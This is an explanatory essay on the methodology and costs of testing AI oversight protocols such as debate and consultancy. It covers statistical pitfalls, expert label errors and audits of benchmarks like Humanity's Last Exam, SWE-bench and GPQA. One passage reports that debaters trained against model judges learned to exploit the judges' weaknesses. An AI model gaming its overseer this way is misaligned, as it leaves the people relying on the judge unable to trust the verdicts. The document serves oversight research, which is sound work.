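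Scoring all ten protocols on the same 100 questions reduces the exaggeration somewhat, because an easy set then helps every protocol equally. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the expected exaggeration falls from 6.7 points to 4.7. But the team then sees the same questions every round and may design rules that suit them. Using 400 questions per protocol would halve the original exaggeration to 3.3 points, but it would cost four times as much.

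Refinement still works when some protocols really are better than others. If true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the same size as the chance error, the top-scoring protocol will on average score about 9.4 points above the typical one but be only about 4.7 points more accurate. The team will have found a better protocol but will overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

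A high target gives some protection against lucky scores. If all ten protocols have a true accuracy of 75%, the chance that any of them scores 90 or more out of 100 is well under 1%. Luck can easily produce the five-point gains that many comparisons look for, but it will rarely get a mediocre protocol past the threshold Barnes and colleagues set. Internal testing has a different weakness, since colleagues who have watched many debates may learn to recognise dishonest tricks that an ordinary judge would miss.

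### What an honest final test costs

The standard remedy is to hold out a set of questions and use them only once, after the researchers have chosen a protocol and stopped changing it. About 800 held-out questions would give the chosen protocol's accuracy to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. At the rates assumed earlier, this would cost $20,000 and take the panel of 20 specialists two months. If the result is disappointing and the researchers revise the protocol again, they need another unused set.

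Trying ten protocols on 100 outputs each takes 1,000 expert verdicts, or $25,000. Comparing the winner with a baseline on fresh items, in a test able to detect a rise from 75% to 80%, costs another $54,500. The total of $79,500 is 46% more than testing one protocol chosen in advance, and it covers only one attempt at the final test.

Researchers can also guard against false successes by preregistering the test. Before collecting any results, they publish a plan stating which protocol they will test, on how many items, and with what measure and analysis, so they can't pick a favourable measure or stopping point afterwards. If a team compares ten useless protocols with a baseline at the usual 5% threshold, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one false success. Committing to one comparison in the plan avoids this. The team could instead keep all ten and tighten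 the threshold to 0.5% for each, but every arm would then need about 1,850 items instead of 1,090. Ten protocols and a shared baseline would need 20,350 verdicts, costing about $509,000.

The main drawback of preregistration is lost flexibility. If researchers notice a fault on the second day, they can either finish testing a protocol they no longer believe in or discard the verdicts they have paid for and start again. They may also commit to a measure that others later reject. Most debate experiments have measured how often the judge is right, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that this is the wrong way to evaluate a protocol for alignment. It therefore makes sense to refine the protocol informally first and preregister only the final test.

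### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

An experiment at Anthropic shows how held-out questions work when stored labels and language models replace most of the people. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training debaters and a judge together, all based on Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and each was reduced from four answers to two. A debater that could read the passage wrote an argument for each answer. The judge could not read the passage, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it.

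Each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's, because models in earlier work at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Training rewarded a debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and the judge learned from the correct answers. The team used 1,586 questions for training and held out 500.

The judge's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions as the first judge, but saw only the questions and answers, without any arguments. Its accuracy on the held-out questions stayed at about 67% because it had only memorised the correct answers to the training questions. If the team had scored the judges on the training questions, this memorisation would have looked like better judgment.

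But the held-out questions came from the same dataset, so they could not show whether the judge had learned to evaluate arguments about other subjects. The *Update* calls the lack of further tasks and data the biggest bottleneck. It proposes training debaters and a judge on several tasks, then freezing the judge and seeing whether it becomes reliable on a new task as the debaters improve. Such a test uses up a whole task, because a task that has shaped the judge or the protocol is no longer new. The *Update* also proposes experiments with human judges.

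Researchers have since continued to train debaters against model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites one project in which training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Replacing the participants with weaker models

The main way researchers can save time is to have a weak language model play the non-expert, as Kenton and colleagues did. This is known as artificial sandwiching. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a whole book. An experiment with people usually takes several weeks to set up, but with models researchers can try a new idea in a few hours. They can also use any task that the weak model cannot do alone.

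Artificial sandwiching, in which a weak model oversees a larger version of the same model, may not test oversight. Such a test needs an assistant that cannot be relied on to use its abilities for the user, but the larger model may only be more capable. The weak model would then do best by asking for the answer and accepting it. Its score would approach the deference baseline, the accuracy a participant would get by always accepting the model's answer.

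Researchers can create a conflict artificially, as in debate, where they tell one of the strong models to argue for the wrong answer. That works for protocols in which the sides oppose each other, but not for the many situations in which a person just asks a model for help. Another suggestion was to give a weak chess program a strong adviser that sometimes recommends bad moves. But the weak program might only have to filter out noise, which is easier than dealing with an adviser whose errors are systematic or deliberate.

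Replacing non-expert participants with a weak model also saves less than it might seem to, because those participants are relatively cheap. On a fuzzy task, experts still have to judge what the weak model accepted. A new round is nearly free only on tasks with stored labels.

### Do models judge debates as people do?

Carro and colleagues tested the substitution by showing debates to both people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, over three rounds of up to 100 words each. Participants chose the statement they believed, read the debate, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single model that defended one statement. In a third condition, participants read a debate and then answered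 a different question on the same topic, which tested whether the benefit carried over.

| Human judges | Participants | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The *p* value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the protocol had no effect. In the first row, 19 people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which gives a *p* value of about 0.003 before correction. Because Carro and colleagues ran many tests, they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises *p* values to account for the number of tests. The corrected value is the 0.028 in the table, and a moderately weaker effect would not have been statistically significant.

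The improvement seems real but modest. With 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. The debate group also happened to start about ten points below the other two, so part of its rise may be a return to the average. However, 35% of the people who started with the wrong answer changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who started with the right one.

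The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is much weaker. Carro and colleagues infer it from the similar final accuracies, 57.6% and 58.4%. But their interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so most of the gain could have disappeared. The adjusted *p* value of 1.0 does not show that there was no benefit either, because the correction raised it to the maximum from about 0.14. An experiment would need about 275 participants, three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 58.4% from guessing.

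Most of the model judges, however, could already answer many of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which they told each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. The table gives accuracy before and after debate, and asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant after correction.

| Model judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
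|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

None of these gains matches the human judges' gain of 16 points. All three small open-source models became less accurate when they judged without an assigned belief, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but there were only 45 of them and the rise was not significant by itself. By contrast, with an assigned false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

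The comparison is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. A model that starts at 85% has at most 15 points to gain, and GPT-5.2's error rate fell by 37%, compared with 28% for humans. Assigning beliefs to the models lowered their starting accuracy but created another problem. The models were told to answer from a given perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that model judges did benefit in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters had read a text that the judges could not see.

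Even with these reservations, the results are a reason not to refine a protocol on models alone. A team using Claude Sonnet 4 in place of human judges would probably have dropped debate, while a team using GPT-5.2 would have kept it. Model judges can still help find crude faults, such as debaters who ignore each other. But they are a poor basis for choosing between protocols that differ by a few points, and people still have to judge the final test.

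Relying on human participants limited how many variants Carro and colleagues could test. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, whereas their model judges made more than 75,000 decisions. Each person took part in only one debate or consultancy, to prevent one from influencing the next, so every new variant needed new participants. To get around this, the team reused existing data by grouping participants into threes and counting their votes, giving more weight to confident answers. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any human protocol in the study. The rise held up after statistical correction, but the team found that this protocol was the best by comparing several methods on overlapping data, so the 65.3% may well be too high. Confirming it would require a new group of participants.

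Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across the five human experiments, well below the rate assumed here for experts. The study avoided the larger expense because no domain expert checked its statements. Carro and colleagues took the true ones from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves. They count as true, for example, the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A specialist could well dispute that, depending on what counts as an organ, yet the study used it to decide which participants on that topic counted as starting from a false belief.

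## How far can the experts' verdicts be trusted?

A specialist might have objected to the statement about 3D-printed organs, but specialists also get things wrong, for different reasons. A clinician who knows the correct dose may misread a decimal point. Two clinicians may read the same advice carefully and still disagree about whether it is good, because nobody told them whether leaving out a rare side effect counts as a failure. Or the whole panel may have learned a treatment recommendation that later turns out to be wrong.

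A second reading will usually catch the misread decimal point, and a clearer standard can settle the argument about side effects. Neither helps when the whole panel shares a false belief, because the second clinician will confirm the first one's mistaken verdict.

### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often support their experts' verdicts by reporting how often the experts agreed. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who approve almost everything will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

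$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each passed as many items as they actually did but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late.

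Suppose a lenient reviewer and a strict one judge 100 answers. Both pass 60 complete answers and fail 20 that get the rules wrong. The other 20 omit only the deadline, so the lenient reviewer passes them and the strict one fails them. The reviewers agree on 80% of the answers. The lenient one passes 80 and the strict one 60, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55.

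In this case kappa is low because the standard is unclear. Random slips lower it too. If two experts apply the same standard but each slips on one verdict in ten, and half the outputs are good, they will agree 82% of the time and kappa will be 0.64. Researchers can't tell the two causes apart from kappa alone, so they have to read the disputed items. A shared false belief doesn't lower kappa. If 10 of the 60 answers that both reviewers passed rely on a rule that the government has since abolished, and neither reviewer knows this, kappa is still 0.55.

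Many researchers don't report whether their human reviewers agreed. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts written by models, in which more than half left this out and fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions. Its reference labels are right with probability *e*, and participants using some protocol are right with probability *a*. A participant scores a point when the answer and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match. If the errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

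$$m = ae + (1-a)(1-e) = (1-e) + a(2e-1)$$

If the experts' labels are right 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9), a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 86%, and a true accuracy of 85% is measured as 78%, so the real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. Every difference is multiplied by 2*e* − 1, which is 0.8 here and would be 0.6 if the labels were right 80% of the time.

The formula also caps a protocol's score at the accuracy of the labels, so even a perfect protocol scores only 90% against labels that are 90% right. If a protocol scores 95% against such labels on a large set of questions, its errors can't be independent of the labels' errors.

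When questions have short written answers, a wrong answer rarely matches an expert's wrong answer, so few wrong answers are marked correct. If the experts are right 90% of the time, true accuracies of 95% and 85% are measured as about 85.5% and 76.5%.

Independent label errors don't change the fraction of the gap recovered if researchers measure all three scores against the same labels. With labels that are 90% right, the scores of 50%, 70% and 90% in the earlier example become 50%, 66% and 82%, and the protocol still recovers half the gap. But if researchers measure only the two non-expert scores against these labels and take the experts' 90% from elsewhere, the fraction recovered falls to 16/40, or 0.4.

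### When the model repeats the experts' mistakes

Experts and models often learn from the same textbooks, so their errors may coincide much more often than chance would predict. Let *s* be the share of questions on which both the label and the participant's answer are wrong. On a yes-or-no task, the measured accuracy is then

$$m = a + e - 1 + 2s$$

The table applies this to labels that are right 90% of the time and answers that are right 85% of the time.

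| Share of the wrong labels that the answers repeat | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 15% (independent errors) | 78% |
| Half | 85% |
| All | 95% |

A protocol's score is too high whenever its answers repeat more than half of the errors in the experts' labels. In an extreme case, shared errors can reverse the ranking of two protocols. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a protocol with a true accuracy of 85% scores 95% if it repeats every expert error, while one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85% if it avoids them all. Researchers would discard the better protocol because it helped non-experts avoid a misconception the experts held.

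Experts giving live verdicts can also be more lenient towards one arm than the other. Suppose both arms are right 75% of the time and experts pass every correct output. They also pass 10% of the wrong outputs from ordinary chat but 30% of those from the new protocol, which come with more convincing arguments. The measured scores are then 77.5% and 82.5%, a five-point gain even though the two arms are equally accurate. The tests priced earlier were meant to detect a gain of that size.

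Showing reviewers a model's answer can also create shared errors. Tallam describes a study in which crowd workers labelled items with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident and pulled their choices towards the model's, but did not make them faster. The same model then scored better against the resulting labels. Expert evaluators should therefore record their own verdict before they see the model's.

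### What audits of answer keys have found

Several well-known answer keys have turned out to be less accurate than the assumed 90%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions meant to lie at the limit of expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. A question could go forward only if leading models failed to answer it. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who also had graduate degrees. Each question received one to three reviews before organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection.

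FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents, Crow, and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Such a contradiction is strong evidence of an error but not proof, especially as the organisers had accepted questions based on unpublished research.

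Rushed review partly explains the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The filter, which kept only questions that models got wrong, probably raised the share of errors. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is kept. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the other questions but never match a wrong answer. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct answers and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. Any oversight test built with such a filter runs the same risk.

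The organisers later checked a subset that included health questions. Their revised paper reported that experts disagreed with the official answers 18% of the time, or 25% under another way of counting the experts' objections. *HLE-Verified* (2026) made a wider revision. Its reviewers confirmed only 668 of the original 2,500 questions as correct without changes and repaired another 1,143, leaving 689 in neither group. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version.

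Experts can make mistakes even in mathematics, where a proof or a calculation can settle a dispute. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the collection with the help of AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch expected most of the flags to be valid but would have people check them. Epoch published the results on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were almost as common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) as in the rest.

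Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Independent label errors would produce roughly this pattern. A faulty answer key can still show which of two systems is better, even when it gives a poor estimate of how often each is right.

Programming benchmarks use software tests as their answer key, and those can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in a real software project. Human reviewers had screened every task, and developers widely used the benchmark to report progress after its release in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised against using it. OpenAI based this advice on an audit, summarised by the blog Useful Machines, of 138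 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. The audit found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which a model had struggled, and faulty tests are a common reason for struggling. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have tests that are too lenient, which let wrong solutions through, so o3 probably appeared to solve them.

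OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement because many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading.

Audits that start from models' failures are efficient, but they mainly find errors that the models don't share. *HLE-Verified* found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or its official answer, so a confident answer that differs from the key is a good place to look. When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it is marked correct, which inflates its score, and nothing flags the question for review. An answer key corrected this way may therefore have far fewer errors, with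 a larger share of them favouring the model.

### How many experts should judge each item?

Researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and take the majority verdict. This works poorly when opinion is divided. If 60% of all qualified raters would call a comment toxic, two panels of five will reach different majority verdicts about 43% of the time. The majority verdict also doesn't show how divided raters are, because a comment that 60% of them call toxic gets the same label as one that 95% call toxic.

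In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator based on five sets of real ratings: two of toxic or offensive text, one of the safety of chatbot conversations, and two of tweets about jobs. In the simulation, model A rated items just as people did, and model B did the same with some random noise added. Model A was therefore always better, so the team could see which divisions of the budget showed this most reliably.

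The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. For accuracy, the share of items on which a model's majority verdict matched the human majority, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. For total variation, which compares the full spread of a model's ratings with the spread of human ratings, 40 or more ratings per item worked best on every dataset.

A simulation with 2,500 toxicity ratings shows how three to five raters can fall between the two. The table gives the share of runs in which model A came out ahead.

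| Ratings per comment | Comments | By accuracy | By total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With five ratings per comment, the researchers can cover only a fifth as many comments and still have only a rough picture of opinion on each. Accuracy gets steadily worse because taking a majority also averages out much of model B's noise and fewer comments remain on which the two models could differ. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that researchers who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if divided well.

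Other studies also differ on whether to use a rating budget to cover more items or to collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases in which as many as 100 ratings per item made the best use of a fixed budget.

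The larger numbers probably do not carry over to specialists. The range of opinion on whether a comment is offensive is part of what researchers want to know, but if two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold, at least one of them is wrong. An oversight test with right and wrong answers is closer to the accuracy case, where collecting one verdict on each of many items works well. This fits the earlier calculation that adding items costs less than paying three experts to judge each one.

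It is harder to decide how many ratings each item needs on fuzzy tasks, because experts may have good reasons to value an answer differently. When total variation was the metric, the best way to divide the ratings on the toxicity data was to collect about 120 for each of only eight comments. A panel of 20 specialists could not supply that many ratings per item, and we could learn little about medicine from eight cases. Pandita and colleagues also could not afford to collect new ratings to check their recommendations.

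When a panel is small, each expert judges many items, so a personal habit such as strictness affects all of that expert's verdicts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) extended the simulations to follow individual raters from item to item. For one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

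Researchers can use a small pilot to find out how much the specialists in a particular field differ. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, has raters score 30 drawings and uses the correlation between two raters' scores, *ρ*₁, to decide how many to use. The average of *k* raters' scores has a reliability of at least 0.75 if

$$k \geq \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}$$

One rater is enough if raters' scores correlate at 0.8, but five are needed at 0.4 and twelve at 0.2. If the experts share a false belief, though, their average will settle on the wrong score no matter how many take part.

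### Guidelines and adjudication

When experts disagree, researchers can write more detailed guidelines or have another expert settle the disputed items. Both raise agreement, but the right response depends on why the experts disagreed. Tallam recommends correcting the verdict if a reviewer missed a date. If the rubric left out something important, the team should change it and recheck the answers already scored. If a question lacks the context needed to answer it, the chatbot should have asked for clarification, and a guess is unacceptable even if most of the experts vote to accept it.

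The chatbot example shows how a guideline can improve agreement but make the verdicts less accurate. If an answer without the deadline is a bad answer, the strict reviewer was right about all 100 answers and the lenient one about 80, so 90% of their verdicts were correct. If a guideline limits both reviewers to checking the eligibility rules, they both pass the 20 answers without a deadline, which raises kappa from 0.55 to 1 but lowers the share of correct verdicts to 80%. A guideline that requires the deadline also raises kappa to 1, but makes every verdict correct.

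Adjudication has a different weakness. The adjudicator normally sees only the items on which the experts disagreed, so errors they share go uncorrected. Suppose two experts each misjudge 10% of outputs, independently. They disagree on 18% of the outputs and are both wrong on 1%, so a perfect adjudicator leaves 1% of the verdicts wrong. If half of each expert's errors instead come from a false belief that they share, they disagree on only about 9.5% of the outputs. That looks like an improvement, but a perfect adjudicator now leaves more than 5% of the verdicts wrong.

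To find errors in verdicts that nobody disputed, researchers have to recheck some of those verdicts using evidence the panel did not rely on, such as a new calculation, an experiment or what later happened to a patient. FutureHouse did something similar when it compared official answers with published research, whether or not anyone had questioned them. The check can be small. If 5% of the undisputed verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict.

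## What kind of task does such a test need?

Experts' verdicts are easiest to recheck when a calculation, an experiment or a known outcome can settle the question, so researchers tend to choose such tasks. But non-experts must also do badly on the task alone, or the protocol has nothing to improve. The model must be capable enough to help them but make enough mistakes that they can't simply trust it. And no single short argument should reveal the answer, because then any protocol that includes the model's arguments will succeed.

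Most people would struggle to work out by hand which two primes multiply to give 8,633. A model might get them wrong, and a mathematician could determine the right answer. But once someone suggests 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, so ordinary chat would look as good as debate on questions like this.

Before their 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues did not know whether any existing task suited the models of the time. They looked for tasks that careful people do badly alone but much better after talking to the model. Whether a task qualifies also depends on who takes part, and the team excluded two of its ten participants because they outscored the model without help.

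The model can also be too accurate for such a test. If it is right 95% of the time, a participant who accepts every answer scores 95%. A protocol that caught two in five of the model's errors would raise the score only to 97%, and detecting that rise would take about 1,500 items per arm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage, and cites the model's high accuracy as one reason improvement was hard. Poor assistance may be another reason, since experts found many of the AI-written research guidelines in the second study unhelpful.

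### Six criteria for a debate question

After trying several kinds of question, Barnes and colleagues listed what they wanted from one:

- Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, but debaters reliably get it right.
- The experimenters can understand it fairly well.
- No simple argument settles it.
- It needs little formal mathematics.
- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because they have seen what happens.
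- Anyone who understands the problem can see that one answer is clearly right.

Some of these requirements conflict. A question that fools smart judges may also confuse the experimenters, who need to know which claims in a debate are true. But the experimenters can read the answer and study the subject first. The team avoided formal mathematics because it was already fairly confident that debate would work there.

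One of its preferred questions was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so a 90-gram cube pushes aside 90 millilitres, however large the bubble. The cube melts into 90 millilitres of water, which fills exactly that space.

This argument is short, but the question still qualifies because the argument convinces only a judge who firmly grasps displacement. Other judges may find it just as plausible that the level drops once the bubble stops holding water out of the way. Judges found the question very confusing even though the debaters understood it deeply.

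A question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys, worked less well. Videos show beyond doubt what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. An honest debater could only have reported what happens, and the team did not expect debate to help with facts that the debaters cannot explain.

Other questions looked sound until the team tried to argue for the wrong answer and found that the question was ambiguous, with a reasonable case for a different answer. The team hoped to fix many of these questions by changing the set-up. Arguing the wrong side is therefore a cheap way to check a question before paying anyone to judge it. It can also reveal an ambiguity that a panel of experts would miss if they all read the question the same way.

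### Missing knowledge, missing time and missing access

Researchers can make someone a non-expert by choosing a subject the person doesn't know, cutting the time available, or hiding the material. All three produce low unaided scores, but they test different skills.

Specialist exams test participants on subjects they know little about. This comes closest to the situation that oversight is meant for, because participants may not recognise good reasoning. Bowman and colleagues found that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident, since they lacked knowledge of the subject and had few ways to check. But the researchers also barred them from searching the web. Some of the knowledge they lacked may therefore have been facts they could have found with a search engine, which a realistic supervisor would have.

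A time limit keeps participants from reading all of the material, but they can still understand what they read. In the 2022 experiment, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. This imitates a supervisor who has too little time to review everything, but not one who has to judge something they don't understand. Participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. If the model paraphrased, they could still search for a distinctive term such as "radium gun" and read the passage around it.

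Hiding the text from the judge simulates a supervisor who can't see what the model has seen, such as confidential records. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* distinguishes this setup from debates in which the debaters are more capable than the judge. When only the information differs, the two debaters and the judge can be copies of the same model, and the judge might need no help if it could read the text.

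*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses this design. It hides QuALITY stories from the judge, arguing that the judge must then decide purely on the quality of the arguments. That is less true when software marks the genuine quotations, because the judge can then trust them. A verified quotation can establish that a character was at the party, whichever debater argues better. No quotation can settle the ice cube question in this way, because a judge could read Archimedes' principle word for word and still not know whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it.

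Barnes and colleagues first tried hidden texts, then settled on physics problems, partly because physics uses concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. They thought debate would have to overcome that difficulty. Success with hidden text is weak evidence about whether debate can help a judge who lacks understanding. How much the choice between these two gaps explains the conflicting results on debate is a separate question.

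Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no privileged text and relied instead on a difference in general capability. They think this difference is largest for their human judges and the small open-source models, and smallest for the proprietary models.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in November 2023, partly to provide questions for oversight experiments. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*. The team tested whether a web search would close the gap between non-experts and experts.

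A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, encouraged by large bonuses for correct answers.

The non-experts scored 34% and the experts 65%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. An expert might disagree with a question's author because the expert made a mistake or because the question was faulty, so the team read the experts' comments. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described making a mistake. Counting those answers as correct raises the experts' score to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions might have been faulty.

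Using 65% or 74% as the expert score changes how much of the gap between non-experts and experts a protocol is measured to recover. If a protocol raised non-experts from 34% to 50%, it would recover 52% of the gap to the lower expert score but 40% of the gap to the higher one.

To get a cleaner set, the team selected 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, that either both experts had answered correctly or one had and the other had missed through a demonstrable mistake. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, but that figure comes from all the questions the team collected, before any selection. The same experts' score on Diamond would be no better as a reference, because the team used their correct answers to choose the questions. An oversight test on Diamond needs new experts to measure the expert score.

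The dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary, and contributors earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein estimates that each question took roughly two hours of paid time: 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert attempts. Half of the paid time therefore went to testing whether non-experts would fail. Dividing the cost of the whole dataset by the number of Diamond questions gives about $606 per question.

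Even so, Diamond is small for an oversight test. If non-experts start at 34% accuracy and each arm uses every question once, their accuracy must rise to about 48% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The multiple-choice format can also offer a shortcut. One physics question misused a technical term and contained a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still identify the intended answer. One of the expert reviewers pointed out that a solver could find it by checking which options satisfied certain mathematical conditions and eliminating the rest. A model could explain this shortcut to a non-expert in a sentence or two.

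### FindTheFlaws

GPQA records which answer is right, so it can't show whether a participant rejected a bad solution for a good reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected longer solutions in which the errors are known. They hoped this would reveal whether a protocol helps judges find real flaws or only teaches them habits that happen to work on easy questions. The collection has five datasets:

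- *Adversarial MedQA* has long answers by an early-2024 version of GPT-4 to 319 medical exam questions. By the exam's key, the model had got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer.
- *GPQA Diamond Plus* has a correct and a deliberately misleading solution to each of 191 Diamond questions. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, checked the correct solutions and made most of the misleading ones subtler.
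- *Modified TheoremQA* has 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance. A model inserted an error into each worked solution, and the team checked the results.
- *Python650* has 648 programming problems, each with a working or faulty program and arguments for and against it. Two programmers reviewed each one.
- *CELS* has 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. At least two specialists assessed every sentence.

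Building the GPQA set also tested the Diamond questions. The specialists disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198, or 3.5%, and the team left those out. It changed the answer options in another 19, most often because a specialist could not otherwise construct an adequate argument for a wrong answer. So a hard question with a correct answer key can still be a poor subject for debate.

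The medical set shows how hard it is to meet all the conditions. The clinicians could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each agreed with the exam's answer key on only 51% to 59% of them. The team excluded from its results the 97 questions on which neither clinician gave the official answer. Some official answers may have been wrong, and British and American practice differs. Choosing mainly questions on which a model disagreed with the official answer would have increased the share of wrong official answers, as it probably did in Humanity's Last Exam.

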